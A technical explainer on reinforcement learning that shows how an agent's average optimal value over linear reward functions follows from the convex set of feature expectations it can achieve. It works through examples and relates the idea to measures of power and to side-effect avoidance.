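# Average optimal value over linear rewards, and the set of feature totals an agent can achieve

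## Background: states, features and linear rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. The average optimal value of a state is the most total reward an agent could collect starting from that state, averaged over many reward functions. If every reward function is a weighted sum of the same few features of the world, then for a given distribution of weights, the average depends only on the feature totals the agent can achieve. Researchers have used such averages to define an agent's power, and have compared optimal values across many goals in order to train agents that cause less collateral damage.

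### States, policies and value

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. The agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, and a policy π, the agent's rule for acting, gives the probability of each action in each state.

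A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum of an endless stream of rewards finite, and it makes an agent prefer to reach its goals sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. We can also interpret 1−γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

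The value of a policy from a state s is the discounted total it earns on average when the agent starts there:

V(π, s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

The optimal value V⋆(s) is the largest value that any policy achieves from s. If the states and actions are finite in number, there is always a policy without any randomness that achieves it from every state at once. Optimal value also satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

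V⋆(s) = R(s) + γ max over actions of E[V⋆(next state)].

To compute V⋆ in a small, known environment, one can start from any guess and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

Optimal value depends on both the state and the reward function. If the reward function changes while the transitions stay the same, the best policy may change, so one has to solve the problem again. Most of the tools below separate what depends on the reward function from what does not.

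### Features and weights

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took highway driving as their example of a task whose reward is hard to write down. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays away from the curb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Listing these considerations is easy; the hard part is deciding how much each should count. They therefore described each state by a vector of k features φ(s), each between 0 and 1, and assumed that the reward was linear in them:

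R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

The weights w hold the trade-offs. A positive weight makes a feature desirable and a negative one makes it something to avoid.

One can now total up the features themselves, discounted in the same way as rewards. The result is the feature expectation of a policy, μ(π, s) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …], a vector with one entry per feature. The value of the policy follows in one line:

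V(π, s) = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π, s).

The weights are constants, so they come out of the expectation. The value therefore depends on the environment and the agent's behaviour only through μ, and on the goal only through w. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) illustrates feature expectations with a maze whose features are the red, green and blue components of each square's colour. At γ = 0.75, an agent that spends most of its time on the greener left-hand side might have a feature expectation of about (0.5, 3, 0.5). If the reward is +1 for green and −1 for red, that behaviour has a value of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. We can compute its value under any other weights from the same feature expectation, without running the agent in the maze again.

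Abbeel and Ng used the identity to imitate an expert whose reward they did not know. If the learner's feature expectation is within a distance ε of the expert's, their policies differ in value by at most ε for every weight vector of length 1 or less. The learner can therefore match the expert's performance without recovering the expert's weights. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still includes this argument.

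The same quantity also appears in an older, separate line of work. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed describing each state by the states likely to follow it, which is now called the successor representation. In 2017 Barreto, Dabney and colleagues extended the idea from states to features in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. Their successor features are feature expectations that start from a state and a first action. The researchers had in mind an agent whose goals change while its environment stays the same. For example, food and water change in value as an animal grows hungry or thirsty, and a producer with a stable production line faces changing prices. Each new goal is a new w. Brantley and colleagues later combined the two lines of work and gathered the feature expectations of all policies from a state into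 one set, which is convex.

Any single reward can be written as a linear function of some features because, as Barreto and colleagues point out, one can make the reward itself a feature. Linearity becomes a restriction when one fixes the features first and varies only the weights, as one does when averaging over goals. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, the world was a grid of 128 by 128 cells, and each of the 64 features marked one block of 16 by 16 cells. A reward that is linear in those features can differ between blocks but must be the same for every cell within a block.

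*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to approximate a reward that is not linear in the features, which is to choose the weights that minimise the mean squared error between the true reward and the linear one. The adequacy of the approximation depends on the discount rate γ as well as the fit. An error of at most δ in every state can change a policy's value by up to δ/(1−γ), which is 100δ at γ = 0.99.

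### One feature per state

At one extreme, each state has its own one-hot feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. The weight vector is then the list of rewards, one per state, so every reward function on states is linear in these features.

The feature expectation also takes on a concrete meaning. Its entry for a given state is the expected discounted time that the policy spends there, and the whole vector is the policy's occupancy. An agent that alternates forever between two states, with γ = ½, visits the first at times 0, 2, 4 and so on, for an occupancy of 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3. The second state gets 2/3. The entries of an occupancy always sum to 1/(1−γ), here 2, because the agent has to be somewhere at every step. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, write Dayan's result in this form: value is the sum, over all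 states, of occupancy times reward. (Their own interest was in whether neurons in the hippocampus encode such occupancies.)

Any choice of features other than one-hot condenses the occupancy. A feature's total is the time spent in each state multiplied by the feature's value there, summed over all states. Two policies that divide their time differently can have the same totals, and then no weighting of those features can distinguish them. One-hot features require a vector with as many entries as the world has states. This is manageable for a small grid but infeasible for a world with billions of states, where one has to use fewer features.

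### Why average over goals

A single optimal value measures how well an agent in a given state could do at one goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use a view from philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money confers power because it is useful for many ends, while a person under physical restraint has little power because they can pursue very few. If the optimal value for a reward R measures the ability to achieve R, then its average over a distribution of rewards measures the ability to achieve the goals in that distribution. Their measure, POWER, is this average with two corrections. The result depends heavily on the distribution, so if all the probability is on a reward for sitting in a dead end, the dead end is rated the most powerful state.

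Work on side effects provides a more practical motive. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the fact that designers often get a reward function wrong and correct it later. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken the equipment. Side effects can also hamper many goals at once, as spilled paint hampers every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even without knowing which one that is. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) similarly gives the agent credit for the reward it could still obtain on an unknown later task.

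This works with a manageable number of goals only if optimal values rise and fall together across goals. In the *Conservative Agency* experiments, five randomly generated rewards were enough to steer the agent away from side effects, which Turner and colleagues take as support for such a correlation. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the test worlds were small grids, each with dozens of states and one side effect to avoid.

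In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried the idea in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. Learning the optimal values of rewards drawn at random over everything on the screen would have taken far too much data, so they trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into between 1 and 64 numbers. They used a single number directly as the extra reward. When there were several, they used sums with random weights between 0 and 1, so each extra reward was linear in the learned features. On one task, the version with a single feature and a single extra reward earned 98% of what an ordinary agent earned, with just over half the side effects.

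That is a surprisingly good result for one feature, and it is the main experimental reason to hope that a few features can stand in for all goals, but the evidence is limited. More features mostly led to more side effects. The paper's explanation is that the richer rewards were harder to learn, so we can learn little from the comparison about how many features a faithful summary of goals would need. Replacing the trained network with a random projection of the screen helped a good deal on one task out of four and only slightly on the others. The side-effect score counted only damage to green cells, so an agent could have ruined its prospects for plenty of other goals without affecting the score.

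The same hope is behind what Di Ventura and colleagues call zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns one representation of its environment in advance and must then act well on any reward it is given, with no further training. Successor features are one of the main tools for this. *Conservative Agency* expressly avoids assuming that the correct reward is linear in features of the state. That assumption makes the problem much simpler, but the goals that matter may not be linear in those features.

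### Four rooms

In an example small enough to work by hand, an agent begins in a start state. It can move in one step to any of four rooms, A, B, C or D, and then stays in that room forever. There are two features, and the reward is w₁ times the first plus w₂ times the second.

| Room | Features | Reward per step if w = (2, −1) | Reward per step if w = (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | −1 |
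| B | (0, 1) | −1 | −2 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | −0.9 |

Under the first weighting the agent should go to A, and under the second it should go to C to avoid a negative reward. The reward in C is zero whatever the weights are. With one-hot features, each room's reward could be set independently, using four weights instead of two, and some choices of weights would give C or D the highest reward.

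If the agent goes to room X, it collects the start state's features once, and from the next step on it collects the features of X at every step:

μ = φ(start) + γφ(X) + γ²φ(X) + … = φ(start) + [γ/(1−γ)] φ(X).

Subtracting φ(start) from the feature total and multiplying by (1−γ)/γ gives φ(X), the features of the room. At γ = 0.9, for example, going to D adds (2.7, 2.7) to the start state's features, and multiplying this by 1/9 gives (0.3, 0.3). The result does not depend on the discount rate γ, so the example does not need to specify one.

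Turner and colleagues make the same two adjustments when they define POWER. They subtract the first term because the agent doesn't control where it starts, and they rescale because the raw totals grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Neither step changes which room is best for a given weighting, since the start state contributes the same amount whichever room the agent picks and the scaling factor is positive. After these adjustments, the agent's four pure choices give the four points in the table. The agent can also decide between A and B by tossing a fair coin before it sets out, which gives (0.5, 0.5).

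## Building the achievable set and reading optimal values from it

The achievable set of a state contains every feature expectation that some policy, possibly a randomized one, can produce from that state. It depends on the environment, the features and the discount rate, but not on any reward. For a given weighting, the best policy produces the point of the set that lies furthest in the direction of the weights, and the optimal value is the dot product of that point and the weights.

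### Why the set is convex

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The achievable set is convex because an agent can randomize between any two policies π₁ and π₂. Before its first move, the agent tosses a coin that lands heads with probability λ, then follows π₁ throughout if it lands heads and π₂ throughout if it lands tails. As Abbeel and Ng point out, the feature expectation of this mixture is λμ(π₁) + (1−λ)μ(π₂). As λ goes from 0 to 1, this point moves along the segment from μ(π₂) to μ(π₁). Mixtures of more policies fill in the space between their feature expectations. With k features, a mixture of k+1 policies is enough to reach any of these points.

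Tossing a coin once to choose between two policies gives a different result from tossing it at every step. *Proto Successor Measure* (Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues, 2024) uses a world of two states, left and right, in which the agent can either stay or switch at each step. Suppose it starts on the left and γ = ½. If it always stays, its occupancy is 2 on the left and 0 on the right. If it switches at once and then stays on the right, its occupancy is 1 on each side. A single fair toss between these two policies gives (1.5, 0.5). If the agent instead tosses a fair coin at every step on the left to decide whether to switch, and stays on the right once it gets there, its occupancy on the left is 1/(1 − ¼) = 4/3.

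The single toss requires the agent to remember how the coin landed, whereas a policy in the strict sense looks only at the current state. This makes no difference to the set. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, give a policy without memory that has the same occupancies as the mixture. In each state s it acts as π₁ would with probability

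λρ₁(s) / [λρ₁(s) + (1−λ)ρ₂(s)],

and as π₂ would otherwise, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the occupancies of the two policies. On the left, this probability is (½·2)/(½·2 + ½·1) = 2/3. An agent that stays on the left with probability 2/3 at each step has an occupancy there of 1/(1 − ⅓) = 1.5, as required.

These odds depend on the agent's starting state because the occupancies do, so each starting state has its own achievable set. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi et al., 2019) studies a different set, which contains each policy's vector of values across all states under one fixed reward. That set need not be convex.

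### Construction from occupancies

One way to build the achievable set is to begin with how often the agent can take each action. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s. These numbers cannot be negative, and for every state s′ they must satisfy

Σₐ x(s′, a) = [1 if s′ is the start state, otherwise 0] + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a).

The left-hand side is the occupancy of s′. The right-hand side adds up the same occupancy from its two sources, starting in s′ and arriving there from some state (possibly s′ itself), with arrivals discounted by one step. Conversely, any nonnegative numbers x(s, a) that satisfy these equations are the occupancies of some policy. That policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, ·) over all actions.

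If the process has finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many conditions, all linear. Each inequality confines the solutions to one side of a plane, and each equation confines them to a plane. The solutions are also bounded, because the occupancies sum to 1/(1−γ), so they form a convex polytope. Dadashi and colleagues define a convex polytope as the convex hull of finitely many points, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. Its corners are the points whose removal from the list would shrink the hull.

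In the world of two states with γ = ½, there are four unknowns and two equations:

stay left + switch from left = 1 + ½(stay left) + ½(switch from right)

stay right + switch from right = ½(switch from left) + ½(stay right)

This leaves a two-dimensional region, which is a triangle with these corners:

| Policy | Stay left | Switch from left | Stay right | Switch from right | Occupancy (left, right) |
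|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| Switch once, then stay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Always switch | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | (4/3, 2/3) |

There are four deterministic policies but only three corners, because an agent that always stays on the left never reaches the right state, so the action it would choose there has no effect. When Agarwal and colleagues put a reward of 1 on the left state, the corner for always staying was optimal.

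The remaining step is to project the occupancies through the features. The feature total μ = Σ x(s, a) φ(s) is linear in x, so the polytope of occupancies becomes a polytope of feature totals. Projection can remove corners but not create them. With one-hot features, it sums the occupancies over the actions in each state, which gives the last column of the table. The three points in that column lie on a line, so the triangle becomes a segment with two corners. Always switching falls between the other two policies, since (4/3, 2/3) is one third of (2, 0) plus two thirds of (1, 1). This illustrates a remark by Eysenbach and colleagues that some deterministic policies do not lie at corners.

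Every corner, however, comes from a deterministic policy. Each corner of a polytope is the unique best point for some vector of weights. The reward with those weights has a deterministic optimal policy, whose feature expectation must be that corner because no other point does as well. A process with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| deterministic policies, so the achievable set has at most that many corners.

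Eysenbach and colleagues describe this picture for occupancies. For every reward on states, some reward-maximizing policy lies at a corner, and every corner maximizes some reward. They used these facts to judge methods that teach an agent "skills" before it has any reward to pursue. These methods make the skills as informative as possible about which states the agent visits. This puts every skill at a corner, so each one is optimal for some reward. But unless the corners are arranged in a special way, the methods find at most |S| distinct skills, while there can be as many as |A|^|S| corners.

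Rewarding one state and action at a time doesn't find all the corners either. Eysenbach and colleagues give a three-state example where no policy found this way is optimal for a reward function that gives equal reward in two of the states. They knew of no tractable algorithm for finding every corner.

### The set-valued Bellman backup

Brantley and colleagues build the set by a recursion like the one for optimal values, except that it carries a set of feature totals for each state instead of a number. Their version also covers agents that cannot see which state they are in. If the agent does see its state, the procedure is as follows. Begin with K(s) = {0} for every state s, because an agent with no steps left collects nothing. Then repeat two operations:

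1. For each action a, form the totals available to an agent that begins with a: Kₐ(s) = φ(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) K(s′), summing over the next states s′.
2. Replace K(s) with the convex hull of all the sets Kₐ(s) together.

The sum of sets contains every point obtained by adding one point from each set. The agent can achieve all these combinations because it can plan separately for each state it might reach. Taking the convex hull accounts for randomizing over the first action. If action a leads to a single next state with certainty, Kₐ(s) is that state's set scaled by γ and shifted by φ(s).

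Brantley and colleagues drew the achievable sets for a 3×3 grid with two features. The set for the bottom-left square is the convex hull of four pieces, one for each direction of movement. The piece for "up" is a shrunken and shifted copy of the set for the square above. The set for the top-left square has five corners, each optimal for a different reward. The bottom-left corner of this set comes from always going down, which is optimal when both weights are −1.

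Each pass multiplies the distance to the final sets by at most γ. The distance between two sets here is the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. For the four rooms at γ = 0.9, the set for room A is a single point, which is (1, 0) after one pass, then (1.9, 0), then (2.71, 0), and approaches (10, 0). The error is 7.29 after three passes and takes 66 passes to fall below 0.01. In the limit, the set for the start state is the convex hull of (9, 0), (0, 9), (0, 0) and (2.7, 2.7), shifted by φ(start).

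After the two adjustments from the previous section, which remove φ(start) and multiply by 1/9, the set is a right triangle. The right angle is at C, at the origin. From there one side runs along the first feature axis to A and another along the second axis to B, each of length 1, and a slanted side joins A to B. D lies inside the triangle, at (0.3, 0.3). In fact

D = 0.3·A + 0.3·B + 0.4·C,

so an agent that draws lots and goes to A, B or C with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40% gets the same expected features as one that goes to D.

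An agent can also use the recursion to reach any chosen point of the set, one step at a time. It writes the target as a weighted average of points from the sets Kₐ(s) and uses the weights as probabilities for choosing the action. The point for the action it chose then determines a new target for each possible next state. Brantley and colleagues use this method to imitate a demonstration by matching its feature totals.

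### Optimal value as a support function

The value of a policy is w·μ, and the achievable set K(s) contains exactly the vectors μ that policies can produce from s. The optimal value is therefore

V⋆(s) = max over μ in K(s) of w·μ = h(w),

where h is the support function of K(s). To picture it in two dimensions, draw a line perpendicular to w and slide it in the direction of w until it is about to leave the set. If w has length 1, h(w) is the distance from the origin to the line in that last position, with a minus sign if the line is behind the origin. With three features the line becomes a plane.

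The weights w = (0.6, 0.8) have length 1 and give rooms A, B, C and D scores of 0.6, 0.8, 0 and 0.42, so the agent should go to B, and h(w) = 0.8. The line 0.6x + 0.8y = 0.8 touches the triangle only at B and is 0.8 from the origin. At γ = 0.9, we undo the adjustments by multiplying h(w) by 9 and adding the reward at the start, which gives an optimal value of 7.2 + w·φ(start). For the opposite weights, (−0.6, −0.8), the best room is C and the support function is 0. The corresponding line passes through C, parallel to the first, and the triangle lies in the gap of 0.8 between them. The mean width is the average of this gap over all directions.

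For any weights, the support function of the four rooms is h(w) = max(w₁, w₂, 0). Room D does not appear in the formula.

The set-valued backup and the ordinary Bellman equation are closely related. When one adds sets, their support functions add, and when one takes the convex hull of several sets, the new support function is the largest of theirs. Applying these rules to the two steps of the backup gives

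h(w) at s = w·φ(s) + γ max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [h(w) at s′].

This is the Bellman equation for the reward w·φ, so one pass of the set-valued backup performs an ordinary pass for all weightings at once. An action a is optimal if Kₐ(s) contains a best point.

**Scaling the weights.** The function h is positively homogeneous, meaning that h(cw) = c·h(w) for every c ≥ 0. Doubling every weight doubles the optimal value but doesn't change the best policies, which depend only on the direction of w. The rule fails for negative c. In the four rooms, h(1, 0) = 1 but h(−1, 0) = 0, because the agent can avoid the first feature entirely.

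The support function is convex, which means its value at the average of two weightings is at most the average of its values at each. The agent earns 1 in room A with weights (1, 0) and 1 in room B with weights (0, 1). With the average weights, (0.5, 0.5), it earns 0.5, which is less than 1, the average of the other two values. The agent can choose a different room for each of the original weightings, but must choose a single room for the blended one.

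Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves the corresponding facts for rewards on states. Optimal value is piecewise linear in the reward. It is also sublinear, which Turner credits to unpublished work by Jacob Stavrianos. This means that it scales with the reward, and that the optimal value of a sum of rewards is at most the sum of their optimal values. Turner then mistakenly infers that optimal value is concave, but sublinear functions are convex. A concave function with the value 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be at least 1 halfway between them, not 0.5.

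Because optimal value is convex, the average of the optimal values is at least the optimal value of the average reward. If it were concave, the inequality would go the other way. For example, if the weights are equally likely to be (1, 0) or (0, 1), the average optimal value is 1, but the optimal value of the average reward is 0.5. Turner proves this inequality in the same appendix and calls the gap the value of reward information, because it measures how much better the agent can do by learning its goal before it acts.

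**Cones of directions.** Each corner is optimal for a cone of weightings. In the four rooms, A is best when w₁ is positive and larger than w₂, B is best when w₂ is positive and larger than w₁, and C is best when both weights are negative. In two dimensions, each corner's cone spans 180° minus the angle of the set at that corner. The triangle has angles of 45° at A and B and 90° at C, so the cones span 135°, 135° and 90°. If all directions were equally likely, A and B would each be the best room 37.5% of the time, and C 25% of the time.

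Within a cone the best corner stays the same, so the optimal value is linear in the weights. Its slope changes only where two cones meet, for instance at (1, 1), where A and B tie. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, call such weightings "corner weights", although they lie on the borders between cones and are not corners of the set. Their algorithm uses corner weights to choose which task to solve next, adding policies to a collection until it contains an optimal one for every weighting.

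**Moving and resizing the set.** Shifting the set by a vector c adds w·c to the support function, and scaling the set by a positive number scales the support function by the same number. One can therefore apply the adjustments used for the four rooms either to the set or, afterwards, to the optimal value.

### When two sets give the same optimal values

Closing off room D would not change any optimal value under the two features. In general, two closed and bounded sets of feature totals give the same optimal value in every direction exactly when they have the same convex hull.

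For the first part of the proof, suppose the two sets have the same hull. Any point in a hull is a weighted average of points in the original set, so its score w·μ is the same weighted average of their scores and cannot exceed the highest of them. Taking the hull therefore leaves every optimal value unchanged, so two sets with the same hull have the same optimal values.

Now suppose the hulls differ. Then one contains a point x outside the other. A plane can separate a closed convex set from any point outside it, so there is a vector w for which w·x is greater than the score of every point in the other hull. The set whose hull contains x has the higher optimal value for that w.

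An option strictly inside the hull therefore has no effect on average optimal value, whatever the distribution of weights. Two sets with different hulls can still have the same average, because higher optimal values for some weights can offset lower ones for others.

Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, applies the rule to an agent that must give up some of its first actions before it learns the weights. The agent then takes a fixed number of steps through a network and adds up features without discounting. Yang calls the first actions that it keeps a menu. Once the weights arrive, the agent can choose any first action on the menu and plan freely from there. Yang proves that three conditions are equivalent:

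- The menu loses nothing, whatever the weights.
- The totals reachable through the menu have the same convex hull as all the totals together.
- Every corner of the full hull is reachable through at least one action on the menu.

The last condition follows from the second because a corner is never a mixture of other points in the set, so randomizing among the actions on a menu cannot produce a corner that none of them achieves alone.

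In Yang's example, the operator of a logistics terminal must reserve some of its four departure bays before knowing how customers will weigh two criteria.

| Bay | Achievable totals | Corners covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 2) | (0, 0), (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 2), (2, 2) | (0, 2), (2, 2) |
| 3 | (0, 0), (0, 2) | (0, 0), (0, 2) |
| 4 | (2, 0), (2, 2) | (2, 0), (2, 2) |

The hull of all the totals is a square. The smallest menus that lose no optimal value are bays 1 and 2 and bays 3 and 4. The total (1, 2) lies halfway along the top edge of the square, so it can tie for best but is never the only best total.

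Suppose the terminal reserves bays 1 and 4 instead and loses the corner (0, 2). With weights (−1, 1), the lost corner scores 2 and the best remaining total, (1, 2), scores 1, so the loss is 1. Yang shows that if each weight lies between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss equals the greatest distance from any corner to the hull of the menu, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in the coordinates. For bays 1 and 4 this distance is also 1, so no other weights in that range would cause a larger loss.

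Mixing cannot replace a corner exactly, but it can come close. In another of Yang's examples, the menu keeps the totals (0, 0) and (2, 4) but loses (1, 3). The lost total is at a distance of 4 from (0, 0) and 2 from (2, 4), but only ½ from the segment between them, so the worst loss is ½.

The theorem also reduces a condition on infinitely many weightings to a finite test. The test uses one vector of weights for each corner, chosen to make that corner the only best point. A menu that loses nothing under these weights loses nothing under any others. Weights chosen for convenience may not be enough. For example, if the totals are (0, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2), a menu of only the first two loses nothing under the four weightings in which each weight is 1 or −1. However, it loses 1 under the weights (1, 0).

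A change can leave the achievable set at the start state intact and still shrink the set at a later state. Yang describes two first actions that lead to separate states, each with a choice between a final feature of 0 and one of 1. If one of these states loses the option of 1, the agent can still obtain either total from the start, because the other state offers both. But an agent already in the state that lost the option has a lower optimal value for every positive weight. Detecting such losses requires comparing the achievable sets of later states too.

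The same theorem holds when actions have uncertain outcomes. Yang derives this case from the occupancy constraints and the projection through the features, using expected feature totals instead of deterministic ones.

### How many corners the set can have

With a single feature, the achievable set is a segment with at most two corners, even if there are many policies. In one of Yang's examples, the agent moves at random to one of m states, where it can collect 0 or 1. The probabilities are such that all 2ᵐ deterministic policies have different expected totals, but only the smallest and largest totals are corners.

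Research on shortest paths shows that with two features, the number of corners can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the world. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan (2018), in *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs*, consider a network of n points in which each link has length aλ + b, where a and b vary by link and λ is the same for all links. A path therefore has two totals, the sum of its a's and the sum of its b's, and λ sets the trade-off between them. If a path is the only shortest one for some λ, its pair of totals is a corner of the convex hull of all the path totals.

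Carstensen proved in 1983 that some networks have at least n^(c·log n) shortest paths, for some constant c > 0. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan prove a bound of the same form for planar networks, which can be drawn without links crossing. This refuted Nikolova's conjecture that planar networks have only polynomially many shortest paths. The known upper bound, n^(log n + O(1)), also has this form. If n is 1,024 and the logarithm is to base 2, n^(log n) is about 10³⁰, while n³ is about 10⁹. The true maximum at that size could be far below 10³⁰, since c may be small. *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025) concludes that the problem is intractable in general.

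Yang points out that these networks can be turned into planning problems with two features by splitting some links so that every path has the same number of steps. The difficulty remains under discounting because each position is always reached after the same number of steps, so dividing the features at step t by γᵗ gives the same totals as before.

The constructions need finely graded features. If each step adds 1 to at most one of two features, then after H steps both totals are whole numbers from 0 to H, so there are at most (H+1)² possible totals and at most that many corners. Yang proves that finding the smallest menu that loses nothing is still NP-complete in this case, so no known method is fast on every instance. More features can also mean many more corners. An agent that makes d yes-or-no choices, each recorded by its own feature, has an achievable set with 2ᵈ corners, though a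 menu with a single first action may be enough to reach them all.

The same growth affects the set-valued backup. Brantley and colleagues note that an exact description of their sets can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps ahead, so in their experiments they fixed a list of directions and kept only the furthest point in each. The hull of these points lies inside the set it approximates, so it can understate the support function in directions not on the list.

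Evaluating the support function in one direction takes much less computation, because it only requires solving an ordinary planning problem with a fixed reward. One can therefore estimate an average over directions without listing the corners.

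## Choosing the reward directions and taking the average

The average optimal value of a state s is the mean of its optimal value over random weights w from some chosen distribution:

average optimal value = E[V⋆(s)] = E[max over μ in K(s) of w·μ] = E[h(w)].

The achievable set K(s) is the same for every w, so the only remaining choice is the distribution of w. *Gaussian Width of Convex Sets via Integral Decompositions* (2026) defines the ξ-width of a set, for any random vector ξ, as the expected value of the largest inner product between ξ and a point of the set. The average optimal value is therefore the ξ-width of K(s) with ξ = w.

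The maximum is inside the average because the agent learns the weights before it chooses. An option is therefore most useful if it does well when the others do badly. Zhou, Kozdoba and Mannor (2026), in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families*, give an example of three actions with features (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (−0.1, 1). The weights are equally likely to be (1, 0) or (0, 1). Individually, the actions earn 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45 on average, so someone who ranks them by these averages would keep the first two. But an agent with the first two earns only 0.55 on average, while an agent with the first and third earns 1, because it has a good action for either weighting.

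### Every direction equally likely

Suppose that w has length 1 and is equally likely to point in any direction, so that it is uniform on the unit sphere (with two features, the unit circle). The width of K(s) in the direction w is the gap between the two parallel planes that just enclose the set, which is h(w) + h(−w). Since −w is as likely as w, the two terms have the same average. The mean width is therefore twice the average optimal value:

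average optimal value = ½ × mean width.

The pairing of w with −w works for any distribution in which opposite weightings are equally likely. The average optimal value is then half the average width under that distribution, though this average width differs from the usual mean width if some directions are more likely than others. If the weights cannot be negative, −w never occurs, so the average optimal value depends on only one side of the set and is generally not half an average width.

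In the plane, the mean width follows from the perimeter. If one projects a convex polygon onto a line, its boundary covers the shadow twice, so the width is half the total length of the shadows of its edges. An edge of length L at a random angle casts a shadow of average length 2L/π. The mean width is therefore the perimeter divided by π, and

average optimal value = perimeter / 2π.

The triangle of the four rooms has sides of 1, 1 and √2, so its average optimal value is 3.414/6.283 = 0.543. The cones of directions give the same answer. A and B are each best in 37.5% of directions, with an average value of 0.725 there, and C is best in the rest, with a value of 0. The 0.543 includes the two adjustments; at γ = 0.9, the unadjusted average is nine times as large, or 4.89. The reward at the start state adds nothing to the average because its positive and negative values cancel.

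*Estimation in high dimensions* (2014) states that a set's mean width does not change when the set is shifted, rotated or reflected, or replaced by its convex hull. Hadwiger proved that a measure of the size of convex sets must be a constant multiple of the mean width if it varies continuously, does not depend on position or orientation, doubles when all lengths double, and is additive. Additive means that whenever the union of two convex sets is convex, their sizes add up to the size of their union plus the size of their overlap.

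That is a good argument for the sphere if orientation is irrelevant. In Abbeel and Ng's driving example, however, a rotation would mix following distance with lane position, so ignoring orientation requires assuming that their units are comparable.

### Gaussian weights

It is often easier to draw each weight independently from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The resulting vector g is equally likely to point in any direction, and its length is independent of its direction. Because h(cw) = c·h(w) for positive c, the length comes out as a factor:

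Gaussian width = (mean length of g) × (average optimal value on the sphere).

The mean length is √(π/2) = 1.253 with two features, so the Gaussian width of the four rooms is 1.253 × 0.543 = 0.681. With k features it is roughly √k, as *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* (2012) notes in comparing the two versions of the mean width. (Conventions vary: some authors average the whole gap h(g) + h(−g), which doubles the figure.)

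For a fixed list of features, the sphere and the Gaussian rank all states in the same order, but their averages respond differently when features are added. Adding a third feature that is 0 in every room leaves the Gaussian width at 0.681, because the third weight has no effect. On the sphere, the third weight takes up part of a fixed length, so the other two shrink and the average falls to 0.427. With 98 such features it falls to 0.068, even though the agent can do exactly what it could before. Gaussian weights are therefore better for comparing averages across feature lists of different lengths.

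A third choice with the same symmetry is to draw each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. These weights are bounded and easy to sample, and they give the four rooms an average of 5/12, or 0.417. But because the weights fill a box, rotating the achievable set can change its average. For example, a segment of length 1 from the origin averages 0.250 along an axis and 0.236 along the diagonal. With weights drawn from the circle, it averages 0.318 in both cases.

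### Weights that are never negative

The SafeLife experiments used weights between 0 and 1. If both weights are uniform on that range, the four-room average is the expected value of the larger of two uniform numbers, which is 2/3. Room C's reward of 0 now cannot exceed the reward in A or B, so the agent could lose access to C without changing the average. In general, when weights are non-negative, the ability to keep a feature low does not by itself raise the average.

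Shifting the achievable set by a vector c also changes the average, by E[w]·c. This term is zero for the sphere, the Gaussian and the signed box, but for weights from 0 to 1 it is half the sum of c's entries, which can reverse a comparison. With those weights, a dead end with features (1, 1), where the agent has no choice, has an average of 1, while an agent that can choose among four rooms has an average of only 2/3. With weights on the circle, the averages are 0 for the dead end and 0.543 for the four rooms. The circle gives the right ordering if the average is meant to measure options.

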